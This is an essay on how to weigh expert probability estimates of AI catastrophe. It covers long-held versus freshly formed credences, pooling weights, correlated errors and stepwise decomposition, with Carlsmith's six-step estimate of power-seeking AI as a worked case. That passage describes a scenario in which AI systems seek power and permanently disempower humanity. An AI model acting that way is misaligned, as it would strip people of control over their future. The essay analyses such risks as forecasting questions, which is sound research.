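An old belief can have a weakness that a new one lacks, because its holder may have forgotten why she formed it. In "Internalism Exposed" (1999), Goldman describes Sally, who read about the health benefits of broccoli in the science section of *The New York Times* and now remembers the benefits but not where she read about them. Her belief still seems justified. If she had read the same claim in a sensational tabloid, her belief would seem much less justified, though she would feel no different. Ruth may likewise be unable to remember whether her 10% came from the technical literature or from a stranger at a party.

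On Hedden's view, Ruth's memory of having once concluded 10% is roughly equivalent to a report that another expert concluded it. But if Carr's rule is correct, Ruth's evidence includes everything she has learned, even what she can no longer recall. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that rational people need not proportion their beliefs to their evidence, because requiring them to do so conflicts with compelling rules for changing beliefs over time. Someone who accepts his argument could say that Ruth may rationally keep a credence after losing some of the evidence for it.

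Forgetting has mixed effects on the value of Ruth's figure to other people. Her 10% may reflect more evidence than she could now recite, while Tomas could use only what came to mind in twenty minutes. But she will have trouble revising it. Suppose an argument about deceptive AI systems once persuaded her to go from 6% to 10%, and she has since forgotten the argument. If she comes across it again and moves to 14%, she has counted it twice. If someone refutes it, she will not realise she should return to 6%. Tomas can avoid these mistakes as long as he remembers his calculation, though his estimate of 0.25 for losing control may depend on a talk he has forgotten.

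### Whether people construct probabilities or already have them

The argument for discounting distinguishes reporting a probability from constructing one. Shafer (1981), in *Constructive Probability*, maintains that people construct all their numerical probability judgments. He complains that some Bayesians write as if we had numbers for everything hidden in our minds, which an interviewer need only bring out. In his view, people start with at most vague beliefs, which have no numerical precision and usually little structure. Ideally, constructing a probability gives them enough new insight to make much of their earlier opinion obsolete.

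Shafer thinks people construct a probability by comparing their evidence with a standard example. In the Bayesian version, an expert who says 10% judges that her evidence supports catastrophe about as strongly as if she knew a chance device would produce it one time in ten. She does not have to think history works like such a device. Considering frequencies or imagining the causes of a catastrophe may help her, but Shafer warns that she may never find a satisfactory comparison.

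He also points out that the meaning of a number depends on the theory behind it. In his own theory of belief functions, a person divides a total weight of 1 among sets of possibilities. Her degree of belief in a claim A, written Bel(A), is the total weight on the sets that guarantee A:

Bel(A) = Σ m(B), for every set B contained in A

Here, m(B) is the weight she puts on exactly the set B. Suppose an expert knows of one argument that AI will cause a catastrophe, thinks it has a 10% chance of being sound, and has no evidence that AI is safe. She puts 0.1 on catastrophe and the other 0.9 on "catastrophe or no catastrophe", so her degree of belief is 0.1 that there will be a catastrophe and zero that there won't. A Bayesian who gives a 10% probability to catastrophe has to give 90% to no catastrophe. If Ines's quick "10%" meant only that she took one worrying argument somewhat seriously, a survey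 that recorded it as an ordinary probability would misrepresent her.

If Shafer is right, nobody has a precise probability until they construct one, so the fact that Ruth constructed hers before Tomas constructed his is no reason to prefer it. How carefully each of them constructed it is a better basis for comparison. Someone who examines the evidence for the first time during an interview has done more of what Shafer recommends than someone who attaches a percentage to a long-standing gut feeling.

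In one of their two methods, Lindley and colleagues assume nearly the opposite, that a person has, "in some sense", a set of coherent probabilities, which elicitation distorts. Probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. Their example is a weather forecaster who gives 0.4 to rain tomorrow, 0.8 to rain the day after if tomorrow is wet, and 0.2 to rain on both days. The first two figures imply 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for both days, so the forecaster has misstated at least one probability. Lindley and colleagues estimate the underlying probabilities from the inconsistent answers, much as a surveyor reconciles angles and distances that do not quite fit.

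If this model applies to p(doom), an expert already had a probability before she was asked, and a reader should discount her answer only for errors she made in expressing it. Lindley and colleagues call these measurement errors, as distinct from errors of appraisal, which arise when the underlying probability is itself a poor guide to the world. In one illustration, measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p). An expert whose underlying credence was 50% could then easily report anything from 27% to 73%, and one whose credence was 10% could report anything from about 4% to 23%.

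Ruth may express her credence more accurately than Tomas does, because she has had more practice. But someone can report exactly what she thinks and still be badly wrong about AI. In the same illustration, appraisal error has a standard deviation of 1, so its variance is four times that of measurement error. If Ruth eliminated her measurement error, she would reduce the total variance by only a fifth. Lindley and colleagues chose these figures for illustration, so they are not estimates for AI experts.

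In Lindley and colleagues' model, asking more questions can improve an answer. Suppose that a person directly estimates the probability of an energy crisis at 0.7. Asked about another event that is as likely as not, she gives a crisis a probability of 0.5 if that event happens and 0.8 if it doesn't, which together imply 0.65. The model combines her direct and indirect estimates into 0.67. If the errors in her answers are unrelated, the combined estimate is three times as precise as the direct one, where precision is the inverse of variance. If the errors are moderately correlated, it is only one and a half times as precise. The extra questions help because they let her estimate the same credence in different ways.

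Lindley and colleagues anticipate the objection that a person who had coherent probabilities would simply state them. They reply that someone who makes mistakes may still find and correct her own inconsistencies "in a more reflective mood", perhaps with pencil and paper. Such correction resembles what Tomas did in the interview more than what Ruth did when she repeated a number. It also brings their view closer to Shafer's, since it is hard to tell whether a person who reflects carefully is uncovering a probability or constructing one. Tversky contributed to both views, and Shafer says he formulated his own basic ideas in discussions with Tversky.

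### What older credences tend to have

Nadia and Joel differ only in when they did their thinking, but real experts also differ in other ways, some of which are related to how long they have held their credences.

Ruth has given her 10% in talks, so many people have had a chance to challenge it. If she originally said 20% and came down after someone found a flaw in her reasoning, the change probably improved her figure. Tomas formed his figure alone in twenty minutes, so nobody had a chance to find flaws in his reasoning. But a long-held figure benefits from criticism only if other people hear it and its holder listens to them, so an expert who has kept her number to herself since 2015 has had no more help from critics than Tomas.

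Time also lets people notice what they left out. Tomas decided to ignore the possibility that a group would use AI to design a biological weapon. A week later, he might decide this was a mistake and add two percentage points. An interviewer could give him much of the same benefit by asking again the next day. Ruth has had years to notice omissions, but she will have noticed them only if she reconsidered her reasons instead of repeating the result.

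The evidence behind an old credence goes out of date. An expert who settled on a 10% chance of AI catastrophe in 2019 did so before ChatGPT existed, and if she has not reconsidered it since, she has ignored most of what people have learned about systems like it. If she has kept revising it, her present credence may be quite new, even though she has had one for years. The standing credences that experts maintain best may therefore be among the most recently formed.

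Public commitment can make people careful before they announce a figure and stubborn afterwards. An expert who expects to defend her 10% on a podcast has a good reason to check it first. Afterwards, she may be embarrassed to lower it to 3%, especially if people know her for the higher number. Ines can abandon her five-second answer tomorrow without embarrassment, but she had little reason to take care over it. An interviewer who wants to know how far to trust an expert's figure will therefore learn more by asking when and why she last changed it than by asking how long she has had one.

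## What it means to give a probability less weight

Someone who gives Tomas's 10% less weight than Ruth's may mean that Tomas's answer should count for less in an average of the two. They may also mean that Tomas has less evidence for his answer, or that he would change it more readily. Any one of these can be true of an expert without the others being true.

### Shares, evidence and resilience

A pooling weight is the share that one person's probability gets in an average. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the usual reason for unequal shares, which is that some experts may be better informed or more reliable than others. If Ruth said 10% and Tomas said 20%, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 would give 12.5%. Tomas's share depends partly on who else is in the average.

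The economist John Maynard Keynes used "weight" in a different sense in *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of his *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). The probability of a conclusion depends on the balance of evidence for and against it, while its weight depends on how much relevant evidence there is. New evidence can lower the probability, but Keynes held that it always adds weight. An expert who reads five alarming papers and five reassuring ones may still say 10% afterwards, but that estimate is now based on more evidence. Keynes admitted that he was unsure how much this mattered. *Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments* reports that Jochen Runde has since questioned whether weight always rises, because new evidence may reveal that we know less than we thought. The expert might discover, for example, that all ten papers rely on a single experiment.

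A credence is resilient if new evidence would change it little. The philosopher James Joyce, following Brian Skyrms, distinguishes resilience from the credence itself, and *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with coins. In a version of that example with different numbers, Ahmed has seen a coin land heads in 10 of 100 tosses, and Beatrice has seen it land heads in 1 of 10. Each gives heads a probability of 10% on the next toss. If it lands heads, Ahmed has seen 11 heads in 101 tosses and moves to 10.9%, while Beatrice has seen 2 in 11 and moves to 18.2%.

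Before that toss, Ahmed had ten times as much evidence and a far more resilient credence, yet the two were equally accurate. A common measure of accuracy is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. Both would score 0.81 if the coin landed heads and 0.01 if it landed tails. The extra evidence improves accuracy only on average. If a coin lands heads 10% of the time, an estimate from 100 tosses typically misses by about 3 percentage points, and one from 10 tosses by more than 9. That is a good reason to give people like Ahmed a larger share.

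Resilience is a poorer guide, because it can come from stubbornness as well as from evidence. Babic and colleagues compare two people who both start at 50% for drawing a white ball from an urn. One has an open mind, and the other holds her opinion as firmly as if she had already seen 20 draws. After 10 draws, 6 of them white, the first moves to 58% and the second only to 53%. The second person's credence is more resilient, even though she may have no more evidence. Conversely, an expert who has read everything on AI risk could still expect their credence to change a lot next month, when a laboratory publishes a decisive test of a safety method.

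Low resilience matters most to someone who can wait. According to the reference entry *credal resilience*, information is usually worth more when it is more likely to change our credences. A funder who has to decide today should treat a fragile 10% and a firm 10% alike, but one who can put off the decision has more reason to pay for research if her 10% is fragile.

### The best weights for two independent experts

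Most of the dispute about credences formed on request concerns pooling weights, which have a standard derivation. Log-odds are again convenient here, with 10% at about −2.2 and 20% at about −1.4. On this scale, the step from 1% to 2% is much larger than the step from 50% to 51%, which suits small risks.

Let T be the log-odds that the experts' evidence supports. A catastrophe will either happen or not, so T stands for the answer that someone would reach by using the evidence perfectly. Each expert reports T plus an error:

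L₁ = T + e₁

L₂ = T + e₂

Suppose the errors are unbiased, which means that they average zero, and independent, which means that one expert's error tells us nothing about the other's. If the first expert gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, the average is

wL₁ + (1 − w)L₂ = T + we₁ + (1 − w)e₂

T is unaffected because the weights add up to 1. What remains is error, with variance

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂²

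where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two errors. This is smallest when wσ₁² = (1 − w)σ₂², because at that point shifting a little weight either way would add as much error from one expert as it removed from the other. Solving for w gives

w = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Each expert's weight is therefore proportional to 1 divided by her variance, however many independent experts there are. The same rule applies to the coins: the variance of an observed frequency is inversely proportional to the number of tosses, so Ahmed should get ten times Beatrice's weight. Babic and colleagues reach the same conclusion for people who share little evidence.

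Suppose that standing credences have errors with a standard deviation of 1.0, and fresh ones 1.25. These figures are invented, but they fit a simple case where fresh credences contain all the error of standing ones plus an independent error of 0.75, since 1.0² + 0.75² = 1.25². The extra error might come from haste, or from the parts that someone like Tomas multiplies together. If the evidence supports 10%, an expert with a standing credence would typically answer between 4% and 23%, and one with a fresh credence between 3% and 28%.

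The variances are 1 and 1.5625, so the weights are proportional to 1 and 0.64, or about 0.61 for the standing credence and 0.39 for the fresh one. If the first expert says 10% and the second says 20%, the pooled probability is 13%, compared with 14% under equal weights.

A reader who ignored the fresh answer would do much worse than one who gave it slightly too much weight. The standard deviation of the error is 0.78 with the best weights, 0.80 with equal weights, and 1.0 with the standing credence alone.

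### When experts share an error

Suppose Ruth has a colleague, Miriam, who also settled on a p(doom) years ago. They read the same books and heard the same talks, so when Ruth's figure is too high, Miriam's usually is too. Each woman's error has a standard deviation of 1.0, and the correlation between their errors is 0.8. Tomas has a fresh estimate, and his error has a standard deviation of 1.25 and is independent of theirs.

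Ruth and Miriam are equally reliable, so we can begin by averaging their answers equally. If their errors were independent, the variance would fall from 1 to 0.5. With a correlation of 0.8 it falls only to (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. We can then treat the pair as a single expert and apply the earlier rule:

weight of the pair = (1/0.9) / (1/0.9 + 1/1.5625) ≈ 0.63

Ruth and Miriam each get a weight of about 0.32, and Tomas gets the remaining 0.37. His estimate counts for more than either of the others, even though it is the noisiest of the three.

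This is because Miriam adds very little to what the reader already had from Ruth. Ruth alone had a weight of 0.61 against Tomas, and adding Miriam raises the weight only to 0.63, split between the two of them. Tomas makes larger mistakes, but his are different, so they can offset those of the other two. Including him lowers the pooled variance from 0.9 to 0.57.

A reader who overlooked the correlation would weight the three based on their individual variances, giving them about 0.38, 0.38 and 0.24. His pool would then have a variance of 0.61, almost the same as if he had used Ruth and Tomas alone. Equal weights would have been better, with a variance of 0.57, which is very close to the lowest possible.

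Adding more experts like Ruth and Miriam helps less and less. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones. If every pair of N equally reliable experts has an error correlation of ρ, this smaller number is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

A group of experts whose correlation is ρ can never count as more than 1/ρ independent experts, however large the group. With a correlation of 0.8, ten experts count as 1.22 independent ones, and a thousand count as just under 1.25. Tomas would get about a third of the weight even against those thousand.

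It is hard to say whether 0.8 is a realistic correlation. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between experts in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. But these are between the experts' judgments, and two doctors may agree because both are right. The calculation uses the correlation between the experts' errors, which could be much lower.

Tomas's independence is an even stronger assumption, since he reads the same literature. If his error correlated at 0.5 with both Ruth's and Miriam's, his best weight would fall to 0.23. He outweighs each of them only if that correlation is below about 0.19. Above 0.72, the formula would give him a negative weight. Fresh answers can also share errors, for example when a leading question pushes them all the same way. A fresh estimate therefore deserves extra weight when the expert reached it independently, which forming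 it recently does not guarantee.

### Experts who know different things

The model so far assumes that everybody is estimating the same T from much the same evidence. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) distinguishes reducing measurement error, which averaging does, from combining information that different people have. Combining information can require an answer that no average would produce.

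Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, treats each expert's answer as a signal of whether the event will happen. Suppose that two well-calibrated experts, whose probabilities match how often such events happen, both started at 1% for a catastrophe. Each then saw evidence that raised this to 10%, multiplying the odds by 11. If the two bodies of evidence are independent, a reader should multiply the original odds by 11 twice, which gives 55%. If the experts saw the same evidence, the reader should multiply them only once, which gives 10%.

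Shared evidence can also make the right answer lower than anyone's estimate. In one case from Babic and colleagues, two people have seen the same successes but different failures. If each has watched 100 tosses, with the same 10 heads but a different 90 tails, then together they have seen 10 heads in 190 tosses. They should agree on about 5%, although each says 10%.

AI experts are probably closer to the common-T model than to either of these cases, because they draw on much the same published work. Kahn finds that when experts are highly correlated, his formula usually gives nearly the same result as an ordinary average. An employee who had seen the unpublished results of a dangerous-capability test would be an exception, and the best use of her knowledge would be to find out the results.

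### Correcting a bias

A reader who knows that an answer is biased should correct it, because lowering its weight removes only part of the bias. If a bathroom scale always reads two kilograms too high, its owner can subtract two kilograms from each reading and keep using it. Kahn's formula likewise subtracts each expert's bias before applying the weights.

Suppose researchers found that a vivid description of a takeover raises answers formed on the spot by 0.5 in log-odds. They should lower an answer of 15% to just under 10% and leave its weight unchanged. If they instead halved its weight from 0.39 to about 0.2, the pool would still be about 0.1 too high in log-odds, and they would also have lost half of what the expert contributed.

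Overconfidence, meaning giving probabilities more extreme than one's knowledge warrants, calls for a different correction. Kahn moves an overconfident expert's log-odds towards a common starting point. If that point is 10%, and her log-odds tend to be twice as far from it as they should be, her 1% becomes about 3%.

Nobody can subtract a bias without knowing its direction. If a question might have pushed answers up or down by an unknown amount, the reader has to treat that amount as additional uncertainty, which lowers the weight of every answer to the question. This error is shared, because the same bias affects all the answers.

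### Weights when outcomes never arrive

Even forecasters with plenty of past outcomes find good weights hard to estimate. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, traces the variance-minimising rule to the economists Bates and Granger, who set it out in 1969. They also suggested a simpler method of weighting each forecast by its past accuracy and ignoring correlations. In later comparisons across many series, combinations that ignored correlations did better than those that tried to allow for them, because the correlations were so poorly estimated.

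Simple averages often do better than elaborate weighting schemes, a result that economists call the forecast combination puzzle. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes one explanation, that estimates of the best weights vary so much that they can be further from the true best weights than equal weights are. The possible gain from unequal weights is also often small, as it was for the expert with a standing credence and the expert with a fresh one. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still describes the empirical performance of the optimal weights as poor.

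These economists could at least compare forecasts with what happened. Estimates of p(doom) have no outcomes to be compared with, and nobody would be left to check them after the catastrophe. Researchers can still measure how far experts disagree, but disagreement reveals only the errors that the experts do not share. Subtracting Miriam's answer from Ruth's removes T and any mistake they both made. With standard deviations of 1.0 and a correlation of 0.8, their answers typically differ by 0.63 in log-odds. Two independent experts with standard deviations of 0.45 would differ by the same amount. A reader who saw only the answers could not tell whether two experts were both very accurate or had made the same large mistake.

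Kahn suggests that people without enough data should judge the experts' accuracy relative to one another, which is easier than judging it in absolute terms. But the relative accuracy of standing and fresh credences is what is in dispute. Someone who distrusts fresh answers might plausibly guess the ratio of 1.0 to 1.25, and someone who thinks old figures are out of date could just as plausibly reverse it.

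### Numbers that change from day to day

The ratio also assumes that standing credences are steadier, which is not always true. In 2023 Paul Christiano published probabilities for several bad outcomes from AI, including 22% for an AI takeover and 46% for humanity somehow irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He explained that his numbers sometimes change because he has considered new evidence, but normally because each number is "an imprecise quantification of my belief that changes from day to day". He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, and he advised readers to treat his figures as having half a significant figure.

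His example implies swings of about 0.7 either way in log-odds. Around a credence of 10%, that would mean answers ranging from 5% to 18%. He gave the three numbers as an illustration, not a measurement of how much his answers vary. He had also considered all but one of the questions only in passing. The exception, his estimate of a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans will take over, was closely related to his work.

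Even so, Christiano had worked on these risks for years, and his remark shows that someone can hold a view for a long time and still report it noisily, putting a new number on it each time. Ruth's remembered 10% may be just as noisy, if she would have settled on 6% a day earlier, but repeating the figure hides this. An interviewer could reduce Christiano's noise by averaging his answers from several days, but this wouldn't help with Ruth, who would give the same answer each time.

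Forming a probability on request can therefore affect a pool only by adding noise, by biasing the answers, or by changing how much error experts share. So experiments have to measure all three, for standing credences as well as fresh ones.

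## Whether working a probability out in steps makes it more accurate

Tomas reached his 10% by multiplying three estimates, whereas Ines just gave a number. If working in steps made people more accurate, a reader could trust Tomas more than Ines, even though both formed their credences on request. Interviewers could also improve such credences by asking for the steps. Experimenters have found that working in steps, or decomposition, makes answers much more accurate on some questions and less accurate on others. They have mostly tested it on quantities, such as the size of a harvest, and much less on the probability of a single event.

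Few people could say offhand how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970, but anyone can guess at the numbers needed to work it out. If 200 million Americans lived in families of four, there were 50 million families. If 80% of those owned a camera, and a quarter of the camera owners had a Polaroid, then 10 million families had one. At six packs a year each, they used 60 million packs, and if 90% of the packs were colour, the answer is 54 million. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) put this question and these steps to students in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, and give the true figure as 51 million. The guesses here are invented. At least one is wrong, since the country had 57 million families, but errors in the others happened to make up for it.

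### How errors combine in a product

When someone multiplies several estimates, their errors add up on a logarithmic scale:

log(estimate) = log(true value) + ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ

Here k is the number of factors, and each ε is the error in the logarithm of one factor. If every error has standard deviation σ, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the total error is

kσ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]

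Suppose someone estimates a probability by multiplying four factors, and each factor has an error of 0.4 in natural logarithms, so it is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5. If the errors are independent, the logarithm of the product has a variance of 4 × 0.16 = 0.64 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so the result is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.2. Working in steps would then be more accurate than a direct estimate with an error of 1.0, or a factor of 2.7.

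If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance rises to 0.64 × 2.5 = 1.6 and the standard deviation to about 1.26. The product is then typically off by a factor of 3.5, and the direct estimate is more accurate. With these figures, decomposition stops helping once the correlation passes 0.19.

Errors about AI could easily be more correlated than that. An expert who overrates how capable AI systems will become may overestimate both the probability that they surpass people and the probability that people then lose control of them.

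Extra steps also add error. With independent errors of 0.4 per factor, a product of six factors has an error of 0.98, slightly better than the direct estimate, but a product of seven has an error of 1.06, which is worse. Splitting a question further helps only if the new parts are easier to judge than the part they replace. Biases accumulate faster than independent errors. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) point out in *Judgmental Decomposition* that two factors that are each 20% too high make the product 44% too high. With four such factors, the product would be more than double the true value.

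### Experiments with quantities

Armstrong and colleagues gave 151 students at the Wharton School up to five questions. They randomly assigned the students to answer directly or by filling in steps that the experimenters had laid out without knowing the answers. They measured error as a ratio, so an answer five times too high and one five times too low both scored 5.

The experimenters made 13 comparisons, and the students who worked in steps did worse in only one, by a tiny margin. In one group, the median direct estimate of how much tobacco American farmers produced was off by a factor of 103, while the median stepwise estimate was off by a factor of 2.1. Working in steps made little difference for the number of American families, which students could already estimate quite well. It helped on the hardest question, how many postcards Philadelphia pupils had sent in to win a rock concert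 for their school, but even the stepwise answers were typically off by a factor of about 150 or more.

MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that breaking an estimate into steps helps mainly when the answer is a very large number that people have little feeling for. They recruited 280 people through a student newspaper and gave them ten questions, six of which had answers of seven digits or more. Working in steps improved accuracy on five of those six questions but reduced it on three of the four with small answers.

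| Quantity | Typical error ratio, direct | Typical error ratio, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| US bank failures | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |

The question about Argentine immigrants shows how working in steps can make an estimate worse. The true answer was 2,800, and people who guessed directly were typically wrong by a factor of five. The steps required estimates of the population of the United States, which many people did not know, and of other quantities that were no easier to judge than the answer. MacGregor and Armstrong also noted that the errors were not independent. Multiplying several poor guesses that erred in the same direction produced a much worse estimate.

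P(doom) probably does not belong with the questions where steps helped. Experts are uncertain about it, but someone choosing between 5% and 20% can easily grasp the size of either number. MacGregor and Armstrong mention that tiny numbers, such as an American's chance of dying of botulism next year (about one in 100 million), might be as confusing as huge ones, but they did not test any tiny numbers. Steps might therefore help an expert wondering whether the risk from AI is one in a thousand or one in ten million, but this experiment gives little reason to expect them to help Tomas.

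In *Divide and conquer?*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) found no gain from working in steps, even for quantities. They asked people for whole probability distributions over figures from an almanac. Each person gave five points of the distribution, including a value so high that the truth should exceed it only 1% of the time. Some people estimated the figure directly, some followed the experimenters' steps, and some made up their own. Steps had no significant effect on the accuracy of people's middle estimates, or on how often the truth fell where their distributions implied it should. But people who answered directly tended to guess too low, while those who worked in steps tended to guess too high.

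A reader who wants to correct such answers therefore needs to know how people reached them, because the right correction for a direct answer would make a stepwise one worse.

Tomas chose his own steps, while most of the students in these experiments were given theirs. This difference may not matter much, since Henrion and colleagues found that participants were about as accurate with their own steps as with the experimenters'. In a small side test by Armstrong and colleagues, 11 students who made up their own steps did worse on both questions than 11 who were given steps, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

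Working in steps may at least make people slightly less overconfident. In MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment, people who answered directly expected 38.9% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but only 10.9% were. People who worked in steps expected 32.6% to be that close, but only 9.0% were. Both groups expected to be that accurate more than three times as often as they were.

### Groups that learn Fermi estimation

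Research by Joaquin Navajas's group in Buenos Aires is more encouraging. In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano Charreau and colleagues (2026) studied people who discussed general-knowledge questions in online chatrooms, in groups of four. One question was how many steps the staircase inside the Buenos Aires Obelisk has. A group could pool its members' guesses, or reason that the monument is about as tall as a 20-storey building with perhaps 15 steps per floor.

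In the first study, with 500 people, groups whose conversations contained more reasoning of the second kind made smaller errors. The correlation was weak, at about −0.2, and is not evidence that the reasoning caused the improvement. The second study, with 240 people, randomly assigned groups to watch a short video telling them either to break the problem down or to share and combine their first guesses. The groups told to break the problem down were more accurate, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average. Their joint answers beat 73% of their members' original guesses, compared with 63% in the other groups.

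In a third study, 80 people used Fermi estimation in groups and 80 used it alone. Those in groups improved by about 0.7 standard deviations on the questions they discussed, and those working alone by about 0.3 on the questions they worked through. The solo result is closest to Tomas's situation. But nobody spent the same time rethinking an answer alone without breaking the problem down, so some of the solo improvement may have come just from a second attempt.

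An interviewer could apply these results by asking four experts to work out the steps together. However, the participants were estimating amounts that the experimenters could look up. The experiments did not test whether groups would do as well with the probability of an event that has never happened.

### Splitting a probability into cases

There are two common ways to decompose a probability, and their errors behave very differently. Tomas used a chain, in which every step has to happen, and multiplied the probabilities. He could instead have divided the future into cases. If B is some related event, such as an international treaty on AI, then the probability of a catastrophe A is

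P(A) = P(B) × P(A | B) + P(not B) × P(A | not B)

This is a weighted average of two conditional probabilities, so independent errors partly cancel. Suppose the treaty is as likely as not, and Tomas's estimate for each case has an error of 10 percentage points, the same as a direct estimate would have. If the two errors are independent, the error in the average is about 7 points. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 10, no worse than a direct estimate. Uncertainty about the treaty adds some error, but little if the two conditional probabilities are close. Lindley and colleagues' energy-crisis example, in which an indirect estimate improved on a direct one, had this structure.

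Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (*The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, 1988) derived a general formula for the random error in a decomposed probability, given the characteristics of its parts. They used it to calculate how much error decomposition removes or adds compared with a direct answer. The formula covers only random error, so a low value doesn't guarantee accuracy.

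Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, asked graduate business students for probabilities on 32 general-knowledge questions. The students gave some probabilities directly and built others up by splitting into cases, using conditional probabilities involving a related event. The built-up probabilities were more accurate and varied less when the students answered the questionnaire again. Kleinmuntz and colleagues attribute this to less random error and fewer overly extreme answers.

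This is the best experimental support for asking an expert to work out a probability in parts. But the students were judging facts that were already settled, and averaging across cases corrects extreme answers in a way that multiplying a chain of probabilities does not. Multiplying tends to produce low numbers, which helps only if people's direct answers are too high.

There is little evidence on whether working in steps makes forecasts of yes-or-no events more accurate. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who were surprised at how few researchers had compared decomposed forecasts with holistic ones. The successes described in the review all concerned series of figures over time. In one, people estimated the trend, seasonal pattern and random variation separately, and in another, the effects of several special events. Lawrence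 and colleagues also warned that decomposition can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole or if the extra questions tire people.

A blogger writing as niplav (2024) tested GPT-4 on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had resolved after the end of the model's training data. Under one set of instructions the model gave only a probability, and under the other it listed the conditions that an event required, estimated the probability of each given the earlier ones, and multiplied these probabilities. Each forecast's score was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so a perfect score is zero. Direct forecasts averaged −0.439 and stepwise ones −0.206. If these are natural logarithms, the model gave the actual outcome a typical probability of 64% when it answered directly and 81% when it worked in steps.

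Niplav had put a 75% probability on the opposite result. But the direct instructions told the model to write only the number, so the test compared reasoning in steps with no written reasoning. Niplav thinks the gain probably came from clearer and deeper thought, which outweighed the multiplication's tendency to push forecasts towards zero. A fair comparison would let the model reason for the same length in both conditions. GPT-4 was also much weaker than current models, and what helped it may not help a human expert.

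### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated how likely it is that AI systems will seize power from humanity by 2070, and that this will destroy most of the value of humanity's future. He considered systems that make plans in pursuit of objectives, understand how gaining power would affect those plans, and can outdo the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion. He divided the scenario into steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the previous ones had occurred.

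| Step | Probability given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power in harmful ways, doing over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
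| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith reported about 5% and stressed how unstable it was. His central estimate moved between roughly 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%. Given ranges this wide, a reader should treat the 5% much as Christiano asked readers to treat his own figures.

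As a check, Carlsmith redid the estimate in three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The match offers only limited reassurance, because he had deliberately made his probabilities consistent across the versions and acknowledged that he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six steps.

In a note of May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10%. The note gives no new values for the individual steps, although showing them had been one of the main attractions of the original estimate. A reader therefore can't tell what changed his mind. He might have come to expect powerful systems sooner, for example, or become more worried that companies would fail to control them.

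### How the reviewers answered

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to work through the same steps. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists twelve public reviews with each reviewer's probabilities. Their overall estimates ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The steps make it easier to see why the estimates differ and which claim to discuss first. The philosopher David Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate, put the third step at 0.1%, while several others put it at 70% or more.

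The table of reviews also lists each reviewer's overall probability, but these figures are of limited use for comparing stepwise and direct estimates. Nine reviewers gave overall figures that nearly match the product of their own steps, which suggests that they simply multiplied. This match is not evidence that a direct judgment would have come out the same.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Nate Soares were exceptions. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. Soares used the three-step version with 85%, 95% and 95%, and says in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the resulting 77% seems a bit too low to him. Both thought that working in steps had lowered their figures. This shows that some people's direct judgments are higher than the product of their answers to each step, but not which is more accurate.

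The reviewers' answers also suggest that errors in the steps are correlated. Ten reviewers gave separate figures for how hard safe systems are to build and for whether a trillion-dollar failure would grow into a permanent loss of power. Their two sets of figures have a correlation of about 0.8, or about 0.7 without Thorstad. Since everyone was estimating the same two probabilities, reviewers who overestimated one probably often overestimated the other. Ten reviewers are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but anything near 0.7 is far above the 0.19 at which decomposition stopped helping in the earlier example.

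In 2023 Good Judgment, a forecasting company, put the questions to a group of superforecasters. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports their median answers as 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. They were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps and far more optimistic about the last three. The six medians multiply to about 0.2%, but the group's median estimate of the overall probability was 1%, about five times as high.

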